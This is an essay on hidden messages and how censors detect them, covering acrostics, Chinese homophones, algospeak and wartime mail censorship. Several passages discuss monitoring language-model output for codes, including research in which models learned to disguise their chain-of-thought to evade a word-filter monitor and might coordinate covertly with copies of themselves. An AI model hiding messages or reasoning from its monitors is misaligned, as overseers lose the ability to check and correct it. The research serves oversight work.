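The simplest calculation assumes that all 26 letters are equally likely to begin a line. There are 26⁷ possible strings of seven letters, so the chance of getting this one is 1 in 8,031,810,176. David Chiu, a San Francisco supervisor quoted in Redmond's *The odds of Arnold's Fuck You* (2009), did the calculation this way, as did Adams in *Arnie claims X-rated email was in fact an 8 billion-to-1 coincidence* (2009).

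Some letters begin English words more often than others. According to *POL 345*, a handout for a university course in political statistics, about 6.3 per cent of words begin with O and 0.7 per cent with K. Multiplying the handout's frequencies for the seven letters gives a chance of about 1 in 485 billion. Bialik, in *Cracking the Code Math for a Veto Message*, collected several other estimates, from 1 in 180 billion to slightly less than one in a trillion, the last from Steven Piantadosi, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

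The handout also covers a different kind of accident, in which the letter's 85 words were chosen innocently and a typist split them into seven lines by hitting the return key at random. There are about 406 million ways to split them, and twelve produce the obscenity, so the chance is about 1 in 34 million. If Word instead broke the lines at its default settings, as Puder supposed, the obscenity was certain to appear once the words were chosen.

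These answers differ so much because each calculation treats something different as random. The statistician Philip Stark's six calculations, discussed in *null and vetoed* (2009), gave results from 1 in 2,520 to 1 in 487 billion. The 1 in 2,520 figure is probably the chance of getting the right order if the seven letters are already given, since they can be arranged in 2,520 ways. Stark suggested that a better test would be to take whole sentences at random from the governor's other vetoes, string them together and see where the lines broke.

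In *What Arnold Schwarzenegger and the microwave background have in common*, the physicist Ted Bunn objects to the question itself. He points out that the chance of a particular person winning the lottery is tiny, yet nobody is astonished when somebody wins. People noticed the acrostic only after it had appeared, and they would have noticed many others. The relevant chance is therefore that of something like this happening, and Bunn admits that it is very hard to say exactly what counts as "like this". In the comments at Language Log, one reader made the same objection, saying that any pithy insult would have done. Another replied that if you asked people for a seven-letter message to somebody they disliked, this one would probably top the list.

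### Working out a base rate

Bunn's question has an answer once somebody fixes the list of messages that would count. Suppose a program checks ten million line openings against 1,000 target phrases, all of the same length, and that every letter is equally likely. Each opening starts a new string of letters, and each string has 1,000 chances to match. The expected number of accidental matches is therefore

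10,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 26ᴸ

where L is the number of letters in each phrase. This is the base rate, or how often the pattern turns up in text where nobody hid anything. The last column shows what happens if the program applies twenty reading rules instead of one, such as the first letters of sentences or the last letters of lines, and each rule gives it another ten million strings.

| Letters in each phrase | Chance matches, one rule | Chance matches, twenty rules |
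|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 21,900 | about 438,000 |
| 5 | about 840 | about 16,800 |
| 6 | about 32 | about 650 |
| 7 | about 1.2 | about 25 |

McLear's examples of "poet" and "soap" therefore prove very little, because four-letter words often appear by accident. Even for the seven-letter phrases, we should expect about one accidental match, with a roughly 70 per cent chance of at least one. A large enough collection of official letters is more likely than not to contain an accidental insult.

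The governor's set was much smaller, at about 1,700 vetoed bills. Ten lines for each would give 17,000 places where an acrostic could start. If 1,000 seven-letter insults would count, which is generous, the expected number of accidental ones is about 0.002, or odds of roughly 1 in 470. That is far more likely than one in a trillion, but still unlikely. *null and vetoed* also concludes that allowing for all the other possible messages would not make chance a likely explanation.

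David Graff of the Linguistic Data Consortium avoided most of these assumptions by searching the first letters of the lines in the governor's other vetoes. According to Bialik, the rudest thing he found was "espy tit". That result, the timing, the grudge, and a paragraph break exactly where the space between the words should be make a deliberate insult a much better explanation than chance.

### A program that ranks acrostics

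A low probability of chance is not enough to show intent. Seven meaningless letters in a row are just as improbable as the governor's seven, and nobody would take them for a message. The letters have to be much more probable if somebody chose them than if nobody did. AcrosticSleuth, the program that Fedchin and colleagues built to search large collections of text, scores a string of initial letters *s* by this ratio:

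R(*s*) = P(*s* | intended) ÷ P(*s* | chance)

The program estimates the bottom half by multiplying together the frequencies with which words in that language begin with each letter, as in the calculations for the veto letter. For the top half, it assumes that an acrostic reads like ordinary writing. It splits the string into words and parts of words in every possible way, calculates the probability of each split from how often the pieces appear in normal text, and keeps the most probable one. Using parts of words lets it recognize names it has never seen.

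The ratio doesn't give the probability that a string is intentional, because nobody knows how common intentional acrostics are. If one string in a billion were intentional, a ratio of a million would still leave the odds at about a thousand to one against. But that unknown rate affects all strings equally, so the program can rank them from most to least suspicious, and a person can read the top of the list.

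Fedchin and colleagues tested the program on Wikisource, an online library, using acrostics that the site had labelled or set in special type. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's results that are real acrostics) and recall (the share of real acrostics it finds). The program's best scores, out of a maximum of 1, were 0.39 for French, 0.59 for English and 0.66 for Russian. Russian did best partly because many of its acrostics date from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and run for dozens of lines. These scores count as correct the genuine acrostics that the program found but nobody had labelled. If those aren't counted, the scores fall to 0.36, 0.48 and 0.57.

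These are respectable scores for such a rare pattern, and some of the unlabelled finds were new to scholars. The first letters of the first fourteen paragraphs of Thomas Hobbes's *The Elements of Law* spell "Thomas of Hobbes". Fedchin and colleagues believe they were the first to notice this, even though the signature is at the start of a famous and much-studied book. The program also found "survival" in an American army manual, where somebody clearly arranged the letters, but presumably to help soldiers remember the material rather than to hide a message. A high ratio is evidence that a pattern is deliberate, but not that anyone meant to conceal it.

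The program gave a very low rank to a more celebrated example. Four consecutive lines in the middle of Virgil's *Aeneid* begin with M, A, R and S, and some critics think this refers deliberately to the god of war because the passage also contains two ordinary Latin words for war. The acrostic ranks low mainly because it is short. The *Aeneid* has just under 9,900 lines, so if all 26 letters were equally likely, any particular four-letter word would have about a 2 per cent chance of appearing. If critics would have been equally pleased with any of fifty words, the poem should contain about one of them by accident. The nearby words for war add little evidence, because the poem is largely about war. The four letters are therefore weak evidence by themselves, but Fedchin and colleagues leave open whether Virgil intended them, and a literary argument might still settle the question.

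Interpreters can also loosen the rules after they have seen the text. Scholars of Shakespeare have argued over six lines of *A Midsummer Night's Dream* in which Titania appears to spell her name. To get the name, the reader has to take one letter from each of five lines and two from the other. A base rate for that pattern would have to include every name that readers could have made by taking an extra letter somewhere.

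### Checking model output for codes fixed by position

A monitor could check line openings with very little computation. Fedchin and colleagues estimate that anyone could repeat all their experiments in under an hour on a single Mac like theirs. The monitor can work without understanding the text or sharing any culture with the writer, as long as somebody has thought of the right position to check.

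In 2001 Stephen Pollard, a departing leader writer at the *Daily Express*, used the first letters of sentences to spell out an insult to the newspaper's owner. A program that checked only the first letters of lines would have missed it. A language model may also be more likely to hide an acrostic in sentences or paragraphs than in lines, because line breaks often depend on the width of the reader's window. A developer could extend the program to check sentences and paragraphs, then final letters, then every fifth word, but each added check produces more accidental matches.

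Brendan McKay, a computer scientist, showed how quickly such matches build up. Bialik had sent him a short email about the veto letter, and McKay found the word "measures" in it by reading every fourth letter backwards, and "events" by reading every fifth letter backwards. He put the chance of this happening by accident at about one in a billion, but said he didn't believe Bialik had done it on purpose. His program had searched the email for every word in a dictionary, and he made up a story around two of the many it found.

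A developer can keep false alarms down by ignoring short strings. With ten-letter phrases, the program in the worked example should find no accidental matches, even with twenty rules. But it would then miss short messages, and a single letter is enough to choose between plans that sender and reader have already agreed on. AcrosticSleuth's ratio also depends on the hidden letters reading like ordinary language. If the sender encrypted the message first, its letters would look random and score no higher than chance.

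Fedchin and colleagues think that using their program for censorship would be futile, because a writer could always invent another way to encode a message. That seems right for a dissident who needs to get past an editor only once and is happy for everyone to know afterwards. It would be harder for a model that had to communicate repeatedly with another copy of itself, since each message would give the developer another chance to find where the message is hidden. A later section describes experiments on how well models can write such codes.

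Developers also have a much better way to measure base rates than the governor's critics had. Graff could search only existing letters, and Stark could only propose mixing their sentences. A developer can give a model the same harmless request thousands of times and count how often a suspicious pattern appears. If the pattern is as common in those answers as in the suspect output, it is probably an accident or a habit of style. The comparison would fail if the model also put the message in the harmless answers.

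## Homophones and substitute words on moderated platforms

People writing on moderated platforms get past word lists by replacing a forbidden word with one that sounds or looks like it. The reader sounds out the substitute and recognizes the original. An acrostic would also work, but people seldom need anything so elaborate.

Anyone who reads a post that uses substitute words with a little attention can tell what it is about, but for years platforms first checked most posts against a word list. Researchers have begun to measure how many substitutes language models recognize.

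### River crabs and grass-mud horses

Mandarin Chinese has very few syllables for the number of characters it uses. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) counted 12,166 different characters in a large sample of posts from Weibo, a Chinese counterpart to Twitter. Ignoring tone, the rise or fall in pitch that distinguishes many Chinese words, those characters had only 419 sounds, an average of about 29 characters per sound. A two-character word therefore has about 800 possible spellings that sound roughly the same, though most are meaningless. Native speakers can often correct a wrong tone from context.

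The most famous substitute is the river crab. President Hu Jintao's government promoted a "harmonious society", and internet users began to say that the censors had "harmonized" a deleted post. The Mandarin for "harmony" is *héxié*, which differs only in the tone of its second syllable from *héxiè*, "river crab". Si writes in *The Chinese Language as a Weapon* that users, as a precaution against the filters, started to say their posts had been "river-crabbed". Another substitute, the grass-mud horse, appeared when censors began to filter profanity. It is an invented animal whose name, *cǎonímǎ*, sounds very like an extremely obscene insult.

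Some substitutes look like the forbidden word instead. When the chat system in the online game World of Warcraft blocked 自由, the word for "freedom", Chinese players wrote 目田, or "eye-field", which differs by a single stroke in each character. People who knew the trick described 目田 as "freedom" with its head cut off. The two words sound different, so a program that searched by sound would miss the substitution, and a reader who had never heard of it might miss it too.

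Other substitute words make sense only to people who know a particular news story. In 2009, Chinese police reported that a jailed farmer had died of an injury he suffered while playing hide-and-seek with other inmates, and "hide-and-seek" became a term for police brutality in prison. Someone fluent in Chinese who hadn't heard the story could not work out this meaning from the word alone, just as someone outside Solzhenitsyn's circle could not have known that "Isaich" referred to him.

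### How a substitute wears out

When the democracy campaigner Liu Xiaobo died in custody in July 2017, Weibo blocked his name, the phrase "R.I.P." and the candle emoticon. Users mourned him as "Wang Xiaobo" and "Teacher Liu" instead. "Teacher Liu" was the better choice because blocking it would also have removed posts about many schoolteachers. Liu is the fourth most common surname in China, and pupils address their teachers this way.

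A more distinctive substitute is easier to block once censors learn it. Some users called Beijing the "imperial capital", an old term that suggested its rulers behaved like emperors. The phrase became popular, and Weibo blocked it in 2015.

A substitute works only if enough people recognize it, but popularity brings it to the censor's attention. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, found the same problem in a setting with no state censor. They studied Chinese-language reviews of American businesses on Google Maps, where some customers disguise complaints so that owners and translation programs will miss them. "Newspaper eat" is a literal translation of *bào chī*, which is what *bù hǎo chī* ("not tasty") sounds like when said quickly.

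In 900 coded reviews, Wan and her colleagues counted 184 different coded expressions, 111 of which appeared only once. Even the researchers found some of these hard to interpret. The most common expression, which appeared 102 times, was a cute spelling of the Chinese word for "of". They conclude that funny, memorable codes spread and gradually stop hiding their meaning, while obscure ones stay hidden but are harder for readers to understand.

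*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how people who promote eating disorders respond to bans on particular terms by altering the spelling. They also use images and sounds whose meaning only insiders know, and a text filter cannot catch those.

A substitute can also survive for political reasons. Si quotes the novelist Yu Hua, who thought that officials could hardly ban "river crab" because that would outlaw the "harmonious society" they were promoting. A filter could easily tell "river crab" from "harmonious", since the two share no characters. His argument applies better to the ironic use of "harmonize", because a word list can't block the joke and allow the official slogan when both use the same characters.

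### The Weibo experiment

Censors can block a popular substitute because everyone uses the same one. Hiruncharoenvate and his colleagues wrote a program to vary the substitute. It replaced each forbidden word with one of twenty similar-sounding strings of characters, chosen at random. The program favoured common characters, but the strings did not have to mean anything.

The researchers started with 4,441 posts that Weibo had censored, identified the words that had probably triggered the censorship, and selected 608 posts for the test. They used twelve new accounts to publish each post in its original form and in an altered form, then checked every minute for 48 hours to see which were still up.

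| | Original posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to others | 552 | 576 |
| Removed one by one | 31 | 177 |
| Gone after 48 hours for any reason | 226 | 239 |
| Average life of those removed one by one | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

The altered posts were slightly more likely to appear, and the difference was statistically significant. But after 48 hours, about 41 per cent of the posts that had appeared in each group had disappeared.

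The threefold difference in survival time is less impressive than it looks, because it covers only posts that Weibo removed individually while the account was still working, and only 31 of the originals were removed that way. The other 195 originals that disappeared apparently did so when Weibo blocked or froze the accounts that had posted them. Altered posts were also much more likely to be removed individually, perhaps because the filter let them through and human censors caught them later. If so, the substitutes delayed removal only briefly, though even a short delay could matter a good deal to someone spreading news.

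More than half of the original posts stayed up, even though Weibo had censored all of them before. Hiruncharoenvate and his colleagues suggest that the censors cared less about new accounts with no followers and about old news. Their figures support the second explanation, since posts about more recent subjects were more likely to disappear.

The researchers also paid 22 Chinese speakers to read the altered posts, three to each post. The readers reported difficulty in only 52 of 1,824 readings, and for 605 of the 608 posts a majority had no trouble. When asked to name the original words, they got all of them in about 30 per cent of readings and at least half of them in about 60 per cent. Si's claim that readers found the correct meaning 99.5 per cent of the time is too generous, because that figure comes from readers' own reports of difficulty.

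The hired readers also knew from their instructions that sound-alikes had replaced some of the words, which a person scrolling through Weibo would not know. But a real follower would probably know more about the topic than a hired reader did. Two of the three posts that confused most of their readers were about events nearly two years old, and the program had replaced all the important words in both posts.

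### Misses and false alarms

Weibo could have responded by blocking all the substitutes. To estimate how many innocent posts this would block, Hiruncharoenvate and his colleagues searched 11.7 million ordinary posts for sound-alikes of 422 forbidden words. They calculated that each forbidden word would produce about 47,000 accidental matches among the 100 million posts that Weibo users wrote every day. For all 422 words, that comes to nearly 20 million innocent posts a day, or about 20 per cent of the total.

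This rough figure may be too high, because it counts posts containing several of the strings more than once, or too low, because 47,000 is the average for one substitute and blocking all twenty would catch more. Even if the true number were a tenth as large, Weibo would block two million harmless posts a day.

The alternative was to have people check the matches. If a person could check 50 posts a minute, one forbidden word would take more than 15 hours of work a day. All 422 words would take about 6,600 hours a day, or more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts.

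A censor that relies on a word list has to choose between missing hidden messages and blocking innocent ones, and the rarer the hidden messages are, the more innocent ones it blocks for each one it catches. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, where they wanted to find tweets about opioids to monitor the American overdose crisis. "Smack" is slang for heroin, but only 28 of the 5,895 tweets in their sample that contained the word were about opioids. Including "smack" in a word list would have produced more than 200 false alarms for every correct match, while leaving it out would have missed all 28.

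Language models did far better because they could use the rest of the tweet. GPT-5 flagged 30 of the "smack" tweets. Twenty-five were about opioids, and the human annotator had also been unsure about the other five. GPT-5 missed three tweets that were about opioids.

The coded restaurant reviews were harder to detect. Wan and colleagues asked five models whether each review contained coded language. Gemini-2.5-Flash found 92 per cent of the coded reviews, but a third of the reviews it flagged were not coded. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, found only 43 per cent of the coded reviews, though 80 per cent of its flags were correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance. It found 79 per cent of the coded reviews, and 77 per cent of its flags were correct.

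Those results would look much worse on ordinary reviews. Wan and colleagues deliberately collected coded reviews, which made up about one in nine of the dataset. When they read 5,391 unselected restaurant reviews, only 19 (0.35 per cent) were coded. If DeepSeek-V3.2 made errors at the rates its scores imply for the full dataset, then in 100,000 ordinary reviews it would find about 277 of the 350 coded ones and wrongly flag about 3,100 others, or about eleven false alarms for every correct flag. The real ratio might be better, because many of the uncoded reviews in the dataset were included only because they contained something that looked like a code. But a developer looking for coded language in a model's output would have the same problem, and the coded language would probably be even rarer.

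### Algospeak and dog whistles

TikTok users write "seggs" for "sex" because they believe the platform's software will hide or remove videos that mention it. Some wrote "le$bian" for the same reason. TikTok's text-to-speech voice read this aloud as "le dollar bean", and people began to say that instead. Substitutes like these are called "algospeak".

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, define algospeak as changing the surface of a message so that people can still recover the meaning but fully automated moderation is less likely to detect it. They point out that users of algospeak want as many people as possible to understand them and try to hide their meaning only from automated moderation, whereas encryption is meant to keep other people from reading a message.

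A dog whistle is a phrase that seems ordinary to the public but has a further meaning for a particular group. In the 1960s, an American politician could praise "states' rights" and assure segregationists that he was on their side, while other listeners heard a remark about the Constitution. The speaker mainly wants to avoid alarming those other listeners, so the ordinary meaning has to be convincing on its own. "States' rights" is convincing because it is a real constitutional idea, whereas nobody could take "le dollar bean" for a remark about beans and money. Akhmadulina's poem about the French massacre needed a believable surface meaning for the same reason.

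A censor that rewrites text would also affect the two differently. A program could correct "seggs" to "sex" without interpreting the sentence, and the word filter would then work normally. It would leave "states' rights" unchanged because the phrase is already standard English. If it paraphrased the phrase as "the powers of state governments", the constitutional meaning would survive, but segregationists might no longer recognize the signal.

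Fillies and colleagues tried to measure the trade-off between being understood and escaping detection. They took twenty false claims about COVID-19 and disguised up to half the words in each, using seven methods. They then tested seven language models on classifying whether a sentence contained misinformation and, separately, on recovering the original words.

The models usually still flagged sentences with simple misspellings such as "Kovit". With arbitrary code words, it took about two or three in a sentence before most models stopped flagging most sentences, but one was often enough to prevent the models from recovering the original. If people read the way these models do, they would stop understanding a writer who used arbitrary codes before the monitor stopped flagging the text.

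Misspelling a word so that it became a different real word was more effective. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast stopped flagging most of the sentences after about three or four changes, yet could still reconstruct more than half of the altered words after five. These models could decode a disguised claim when asked to, yet fail to flag it when asked whether it was false. A monitor might do better if it restored the original wording before judging the text. But the experiment included no human readers, so it shows only how well models interpret algospeak, and the twenty claims all concerned one topic.

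Dog whistles require a writer to judge two human audiences at once. *SNEAK* (2026), a test of strategic communication, measures a similar skill, with language models as the two audiences. The writer has to send a message about a secret word that helps an ally without revealing the word to an outsider. People scored 91 out of 100 for usefulness to the ally and 34 for leakage to the outsider, while GPT-5.4 scored 63 and 50. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before writing, its hints became clearer to both audiences, and its scores rose to 84 for usefulness and 68 for leakage.

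*IYKYK* (2025), a paper about extremist slang, describes an earlier study in which Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether a language model could explain the hidden meanings in a glossary of 300 dog whistles. The model did better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle was. Recognizing dog whistles in ordinary text would be harder for a monitor, because nobody would have told it which phrases had a second meaning.

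### How well language models recognize substitutes

Language models released up to early 2025 were poor at recognizing Chinese sound-alikes. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, collected 500 comments from the Chinese platform RedNote that contained words spelled by sound. Half were offensive, and the rest were jokes or typing mistakes. The models missed between 42 and 63 per cent of the offensive comments, depending on the model and the instructions. They rarely flagged harmless comments, and GPT-4o flagged only 6 of the 250.

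The hardest cases were those that replaced one Chinese character with another that sounds similar. Letters and digits stand out in a Chinese sentence, but a wrong character can produce a sentence that makes sense. One comment appeared to say that a building was sheltered from the wind, but when read aloud it sounded close to "this idiot has gone crazy".

Asking the models to reason step by step made them worse at detecting offensive comments. GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive comments when it answered directly and 157 when it reasoned first. For the comment about the building, it wrote that the sentence was a general description and that it had checked for offensive sound-alikes and found none. When Guo and colleagues gave it a transcription of each comment in Latin letters, the misses fell to 125, presumably because the model no longer had to work out the sound from the characters.

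*Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) describes a program that searches a text for any string that could sound like a word on a list of toxic terms. It then filters out coincidental matches, and can do this with a language model that takes the whole sentence into account. In 2015, Weibo would have needed hundreds of extra staff to do this, because only people could tell disguised words from coincidences.

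This still requires a list of words to protect, and some substitutes are new expressions that don't sound like anything on the list. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compiled 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired an offensive or otherwise risky meaning. For example, "Android" can be an insult for people with little money or taste, as opposed to iPhone owners, and "failed art student" refers to Hitler. The researchers tested several kinds of moderation on 490 sentences that used such terms harmfully and 134 harmless sentences.

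Commercial moderation services caught between 0 and 26 per cent of the harmful sentences. GPT-4o caught 56 per cent, Qwen3-Max 86 per cent and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash 92 per cent. Cui and colleagues think the newer models did better because they had more recent knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but newer models are also more capable in other ways, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

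Letting an older model look things up is a better test of recent knowledge. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to search the web for unfamiliar expressions, which raised the share of harmful sentences it caught from 62 to 93 per cent. Most of the gain came from the training itself, since a version with similar training but no search still caught 88 per cent. Searching helped most with terms unfamiliar to the original model, raising the rate from 85 to 94 per cent.

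Being able to search also made the model's explanations more accurate. The Chinese for "ice deep underground" sounds like the word for "mentally ill", and people use it to mock strange behaviour. Without search, the model correctly flagged a sentence containing the phrase, but explained it as an insult to emotionally cold people. It had detected the hostility without decoding the phrase, which would be enough for deleting a comment but not for telling a developer what an AI agent was planning.

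The test favoured searching, because Cui and colleagues listed a term only if the first page of Google results revealed its harmful meaning. With search, a monitor whose training data ended in 2021 could still find out why Russians write "since February", but it could not look up a code that two people, or two copies of a model, had agreed on privately.

Carpenter and colleagues came closer to testing that case. They took 80 tweets that used slang for opioids and 80 that used the same words to mean something else, and replaced those words with the names of Pokémon characters. No model could have learned from its training data that these names referred to drugs. The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 which tweets were about opioids.

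On average, 98 per cent of the tweets that the models flagged were about opioids, but the models found only 59 per cent of the opioid tweets. When the tweets used the original slang, all four models classified at least 90 per cent of them correctly. A model can sometimes work out an unknown word from what the writer says about taking or buying the drug, but some tweets apparently contained too few clues. Even partial success could be useful to a censor, who needs only one correct guess to add a new word to a list.

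These models also had an advantage that a monitor may lack, because the researchers had told them to look for opioids. Someone who reviews an agent's work for any sign of trouble doesn't know the subject of a hidden message in advance. A model's broad knowledge can partly make up for this. In another part of the study, all four models classified a tweet mentioning "actavis" as being about opioids, and the human annotator disagreed. The researchers later found that Actavis was a drug company that used to make a codeine cough syrup, so the models were probably right.

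### Models that changed their words

Platform users substitute words to avoid a filter's penalties. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought*, tested whether language models would do the same. They trained small models to solve problems by writing out their reasoning, and penalized them whenever a simple program found an exact match for certain words or symbols in that reasoning.

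In the first experiment, a model had to multiply two numbers. When Skaf and colleagues penalized the usual multiplication sign, the model wrote "times" instead. When they also penalized "times" and several related words, it switched to another mathematical symbol. They then extended the list to about seventy expressions, and the model used a character that looks almost the same as the original sign but has a different computer code. The Warcraft players got past their filter in much the same way with "eye-field".

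All of those replacements were obviously related to multiplication. In a second experiment, the model had to keep track of which side of a coin was facing up, and the researchers penalized the words "heads" and "tails". In one successful run, it began using two letters unrelated to either word. To check whether it relied on them, the researchers inserted one of the letters at the start of its reasoning, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent to about 55 per cent, which is close to guessing. Inserting the same text without a letter had no effect. The model was evidently reading the letters to keep track of the coin's position.

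The model found such a code in only one of the three main runs, even though the researchers tried hard to encourage it. Inventing an arbitrary code by trial and error seems to be much harder for a model than finding a synonym.

The third experiment tested whether a model would also replace words it had not been penalized for using. The model answered questions about what the characters in a story knew or believed, and the researchers penalized it for writing some of the characters' names. It began to use nicknames, initials and general nouns instead. It also replaced names it had never seen in training, and its score on the questions stayed roughly the same. It had therefore learned something more general than a list of replacements, although it never completely stopped using names.

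Skaf and colleagues identified the replacements by reading the model's reasoning by hand, and some of their published examples look more like confusion than a code. One contains speculation about whether a character is called "Mixology". Their count of disguised names may therefore be too high. The substitutions also spread only from some names to others in the same kind of story. The researchers worry that penalizing something trivial, such as swearing, could teach a model to disguise its reasoning about more serious matters, but they didn't test this.

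They call their result steganography because they define reasoning as steganographic if a particular monitor cannot detect it and the model needs it to solve the problem. By that standard, "river crab" was steganography with respect to Weibo's word list, which did not detect it, even though most people who read it understood it as easily as ordinary Chinese.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, object that this is too broad. They reserve "steganographic reasoning" for hidden reasoning in which a model works through one problem in text that appears to be about another. They say Skaf's models avoided the flagged words but still reasoned legibly, without hiding the reasoning in innocent-looking text. They class the result as encoded reasoning, in which a model writes its working in a form that others cannot read but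 does not try to disguise this.

Those two descriptions don't quite fit together, since reasoning that others cannot read is not legible. Each seems to suit a different experiment. Anyone could follow a multiplication that used the word "times", and a reader would soon understand a story whose characters had nicknames. The letters that stood for heads and tails were a real code, though someone who knew the question could probably have worked it out within a few lines. The main objection applies to all three experiments, because none of the models pretended to be writing about something else.

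A language model acting as a monitor would probably have understood most of these substitutes, as a human reader would, but Skaf and colleagues did not test this. The comparison with Weibo suggests that even a better monitor could have trouble if developers also used it to penalize the model. People who write "river crab" need strangers to understand them, which limits how obscure their substitutes can be, while a model's substitutes only have to work for the model itself. If a monitor learned to recognize the obvious substitutes, further penalties could lead the model to use more arbitrary codes, like the coin-flip letters, or to leave the incriminating step out of its reasoning.

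## Wartime mail and the rewriting of suspect text

A censor who suspects that a message contains a code he cannot read can ban all messages of that type, or reword the message and send it on. American censors did both in the Second World War, and developers can reword language model output for the same reason.

### Ten thousand readers

American censors were checking cables between Hawaii and the mainland within an hour of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship on 19 December 1941 to check messages that crossed the country's borders. Its director, Byron Price, came from the Associated Press news agency and believed that only people who disliked censorship should practise it.

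By the middle of March 1942 the Office had about 10,000 postal censors, who together knew more than 100 languages. According to an army history published by DVIDS, the American military's media service, the Office read a million pieces of civilian mail a week and monitored 350,000 cables and telegrams and 25,000 international telephone calls. Each postal censor therefore had about a hundred pieces of mail a week, few enough to read closely.

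*The war on words* (McDaniel, 1972), a thesis based partly on interviews with former censors, reports that the postal stations later handled more than a million letters a day, more than the censors could read. The censors compared the addresses on envelopes with a watch list of 75,000 to 100,000 people and opened the letters that matched. They also looked for familiar handwriting, since an enemy agent could easily use a new address.

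Most of these censors had trained for little more than a week. W. Preston Corderman, the chief postal censor, still thought it was fairly easy to tell from a letter's tone whether it had a hidden meaning, though he could only have known about the hidden meanings that somebody had found.

### Banning what nobody could check

A censor can't use tone to judge a list of chess moves. A player can usually choose from about thirty legal moves, so a single move could carry nearly five bits of a hidden message. A censor who followed the game might notice a bad move, but people with nothing to hide often make bad moves too. The Office therefore banned chess games from international mail. It also banned students' grades, knitting instructions and even small children's scribbles.

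In August 1943 American and British censors stopped people from ordering flowers by cable across the Atlantic. They feared that an agent could use the type, number and colour of the flowers as a code. For example, ten types of flower in five colours, in bunches of one to twelve, would give 600 different orders, enough to carry a little over nine bits of information. Senders of ready-made holiday greetings needed special permission.

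Domestic radio stations censored themselves under a voluntary code. According to PBS's *Reporting America at War*, they cut back on song dedications, and the guidelines restricted advertisements for lost dogs, in case spies used them to send messages.

In all these cases the sender makes a free choice that a censor can't check against anything. A ban removes the channel completely for everyone, but the burden falls almost entirely on honest people. The Office made an exception for companies that relied on codes to do business abroad, because the burden on them was too great. They could use any of nine published commercial codes, provided they indicated in each message which one they were using.

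Secret ink caused a different problem because children also broke the ban on it. German agents wrote with fruit juice and vinegar, and so did ten-year-old boys sending each other club messages. Postal censors couldn't tell the two apart, so somebody had to investigate every case, and FBI agents had to explain the censorship laws to parents.

British censors had similar trouble. *Document of the Week* (Hall, 2025) describes a letter from a Spanish convent in Lisbon to one in Britain, written partly in pictures that stood for sounds. A drawing of a wound (*herida* in Spanish) between a K and an S read as *queridas*, or "dear". The contents were harmless, but the letter ended up in an official file of wartime codes and ciphers.

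### Letters about dolls

Velvalee Dickinson sold dolls to wealthy collectors from a shop on Madison Avenue in New York. In the first half of 1942 she sent five letters to an address in Buenos Aires, and forged another American woman's signature on each. According to the FBI's *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman*, censors noticed the odd contents of one letter that February. In it she wrote that she had left three "Old English dolls" at a "wonderful doll hospital", and she mentioned fish nets and balloons. The FBI's cryptographers concluded that the dolls were probably warships under repair in a shipyard, and that the nets were the submarine nets protecting ports on the West Coast.

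Another letter mentioned a Mr Shaw, who had been ill but would soon be back at work. The destroyer *Shaw* had lost its bow at Pearl Harbor and was about to rejoin the fleet. In a letter written in May, the writer said she had bought a Siamese temple dancer doll that had been "tore in the middle" but was now repaired, and that she was turning a plain doll into a second one. The FBI took this to mean an aircraft carrier was back in service after a torpedo hit, and the navy was converting an ordinary warship into another carrier. The carrier *Saratoga* had left Puget Sound a few days before the letter was written.

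Dickinson later said that the code and its instructions had come from the Japanese naval attaché, and that the names of the dolls stood for types of ship. These letters could tell a reader who had the key which ships were damaged, where they were and when they would be ready, whereas an Aesopian allusion could only remind readers of what they already knew.

Some of the FBI's interpretations were loose. One letter described a family of seven Chinese dolls, which the FBI could link only to several warships that had recently entered San Francisco Bay for repairs. An investigator with a list of ship movements could probably match many innocent letters about broken dolls to it. Dickinson's admission that she had written about damaged carriers and battleships is much better evidence than the decoding.

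The censors had stopped only one of the five letters. The other four came back from Argentina marked "Address Unknown", and the post office delivered them to the women whose names were on the envelopes. In the FBI's shorter account, *The Case of the Treasonous Dolls* (2004), all five came back. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Spy in the Doll Shop*, the government's explanation was that the Japanese had stopped using the address without telling her.

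The women said they had not written the letters, but that the signatures looked like their own and the details about their lives were correct. All of them had corresponded with Dickinson about dolls. One, in Colorado Springs, suspected her of taking revenge over a late payment. The FBI matched one letter to Dickinson's typewriter and the other four to typewriters at hotels where she and her husband had stayed. It also traced some of her hundred-dollar bills to Japanese officials.

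Agents arrested her in January 1944. Prosecutors dropped the espionage charges in return for a guilty plea to evading censorship, and the judge gave her the maximum sentence of ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A strange letter had started the investigation, but investigators identified her from addresses, typewriters and banknotes, which they could use without decoding anything.

### A prisoner's letters home

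German soldiers captured John Pryor, a British naval officer, at Dunkirk in 1940, and he spent the next five years as a prisoner of war. CBS News reported that his letters to his parents in Cornwall seemed to be about cigarettes and chocolate. One letter about the camp's vegetable plot contained military information, according to the BBC's *World War II prisoner's coded letters deciphered*.

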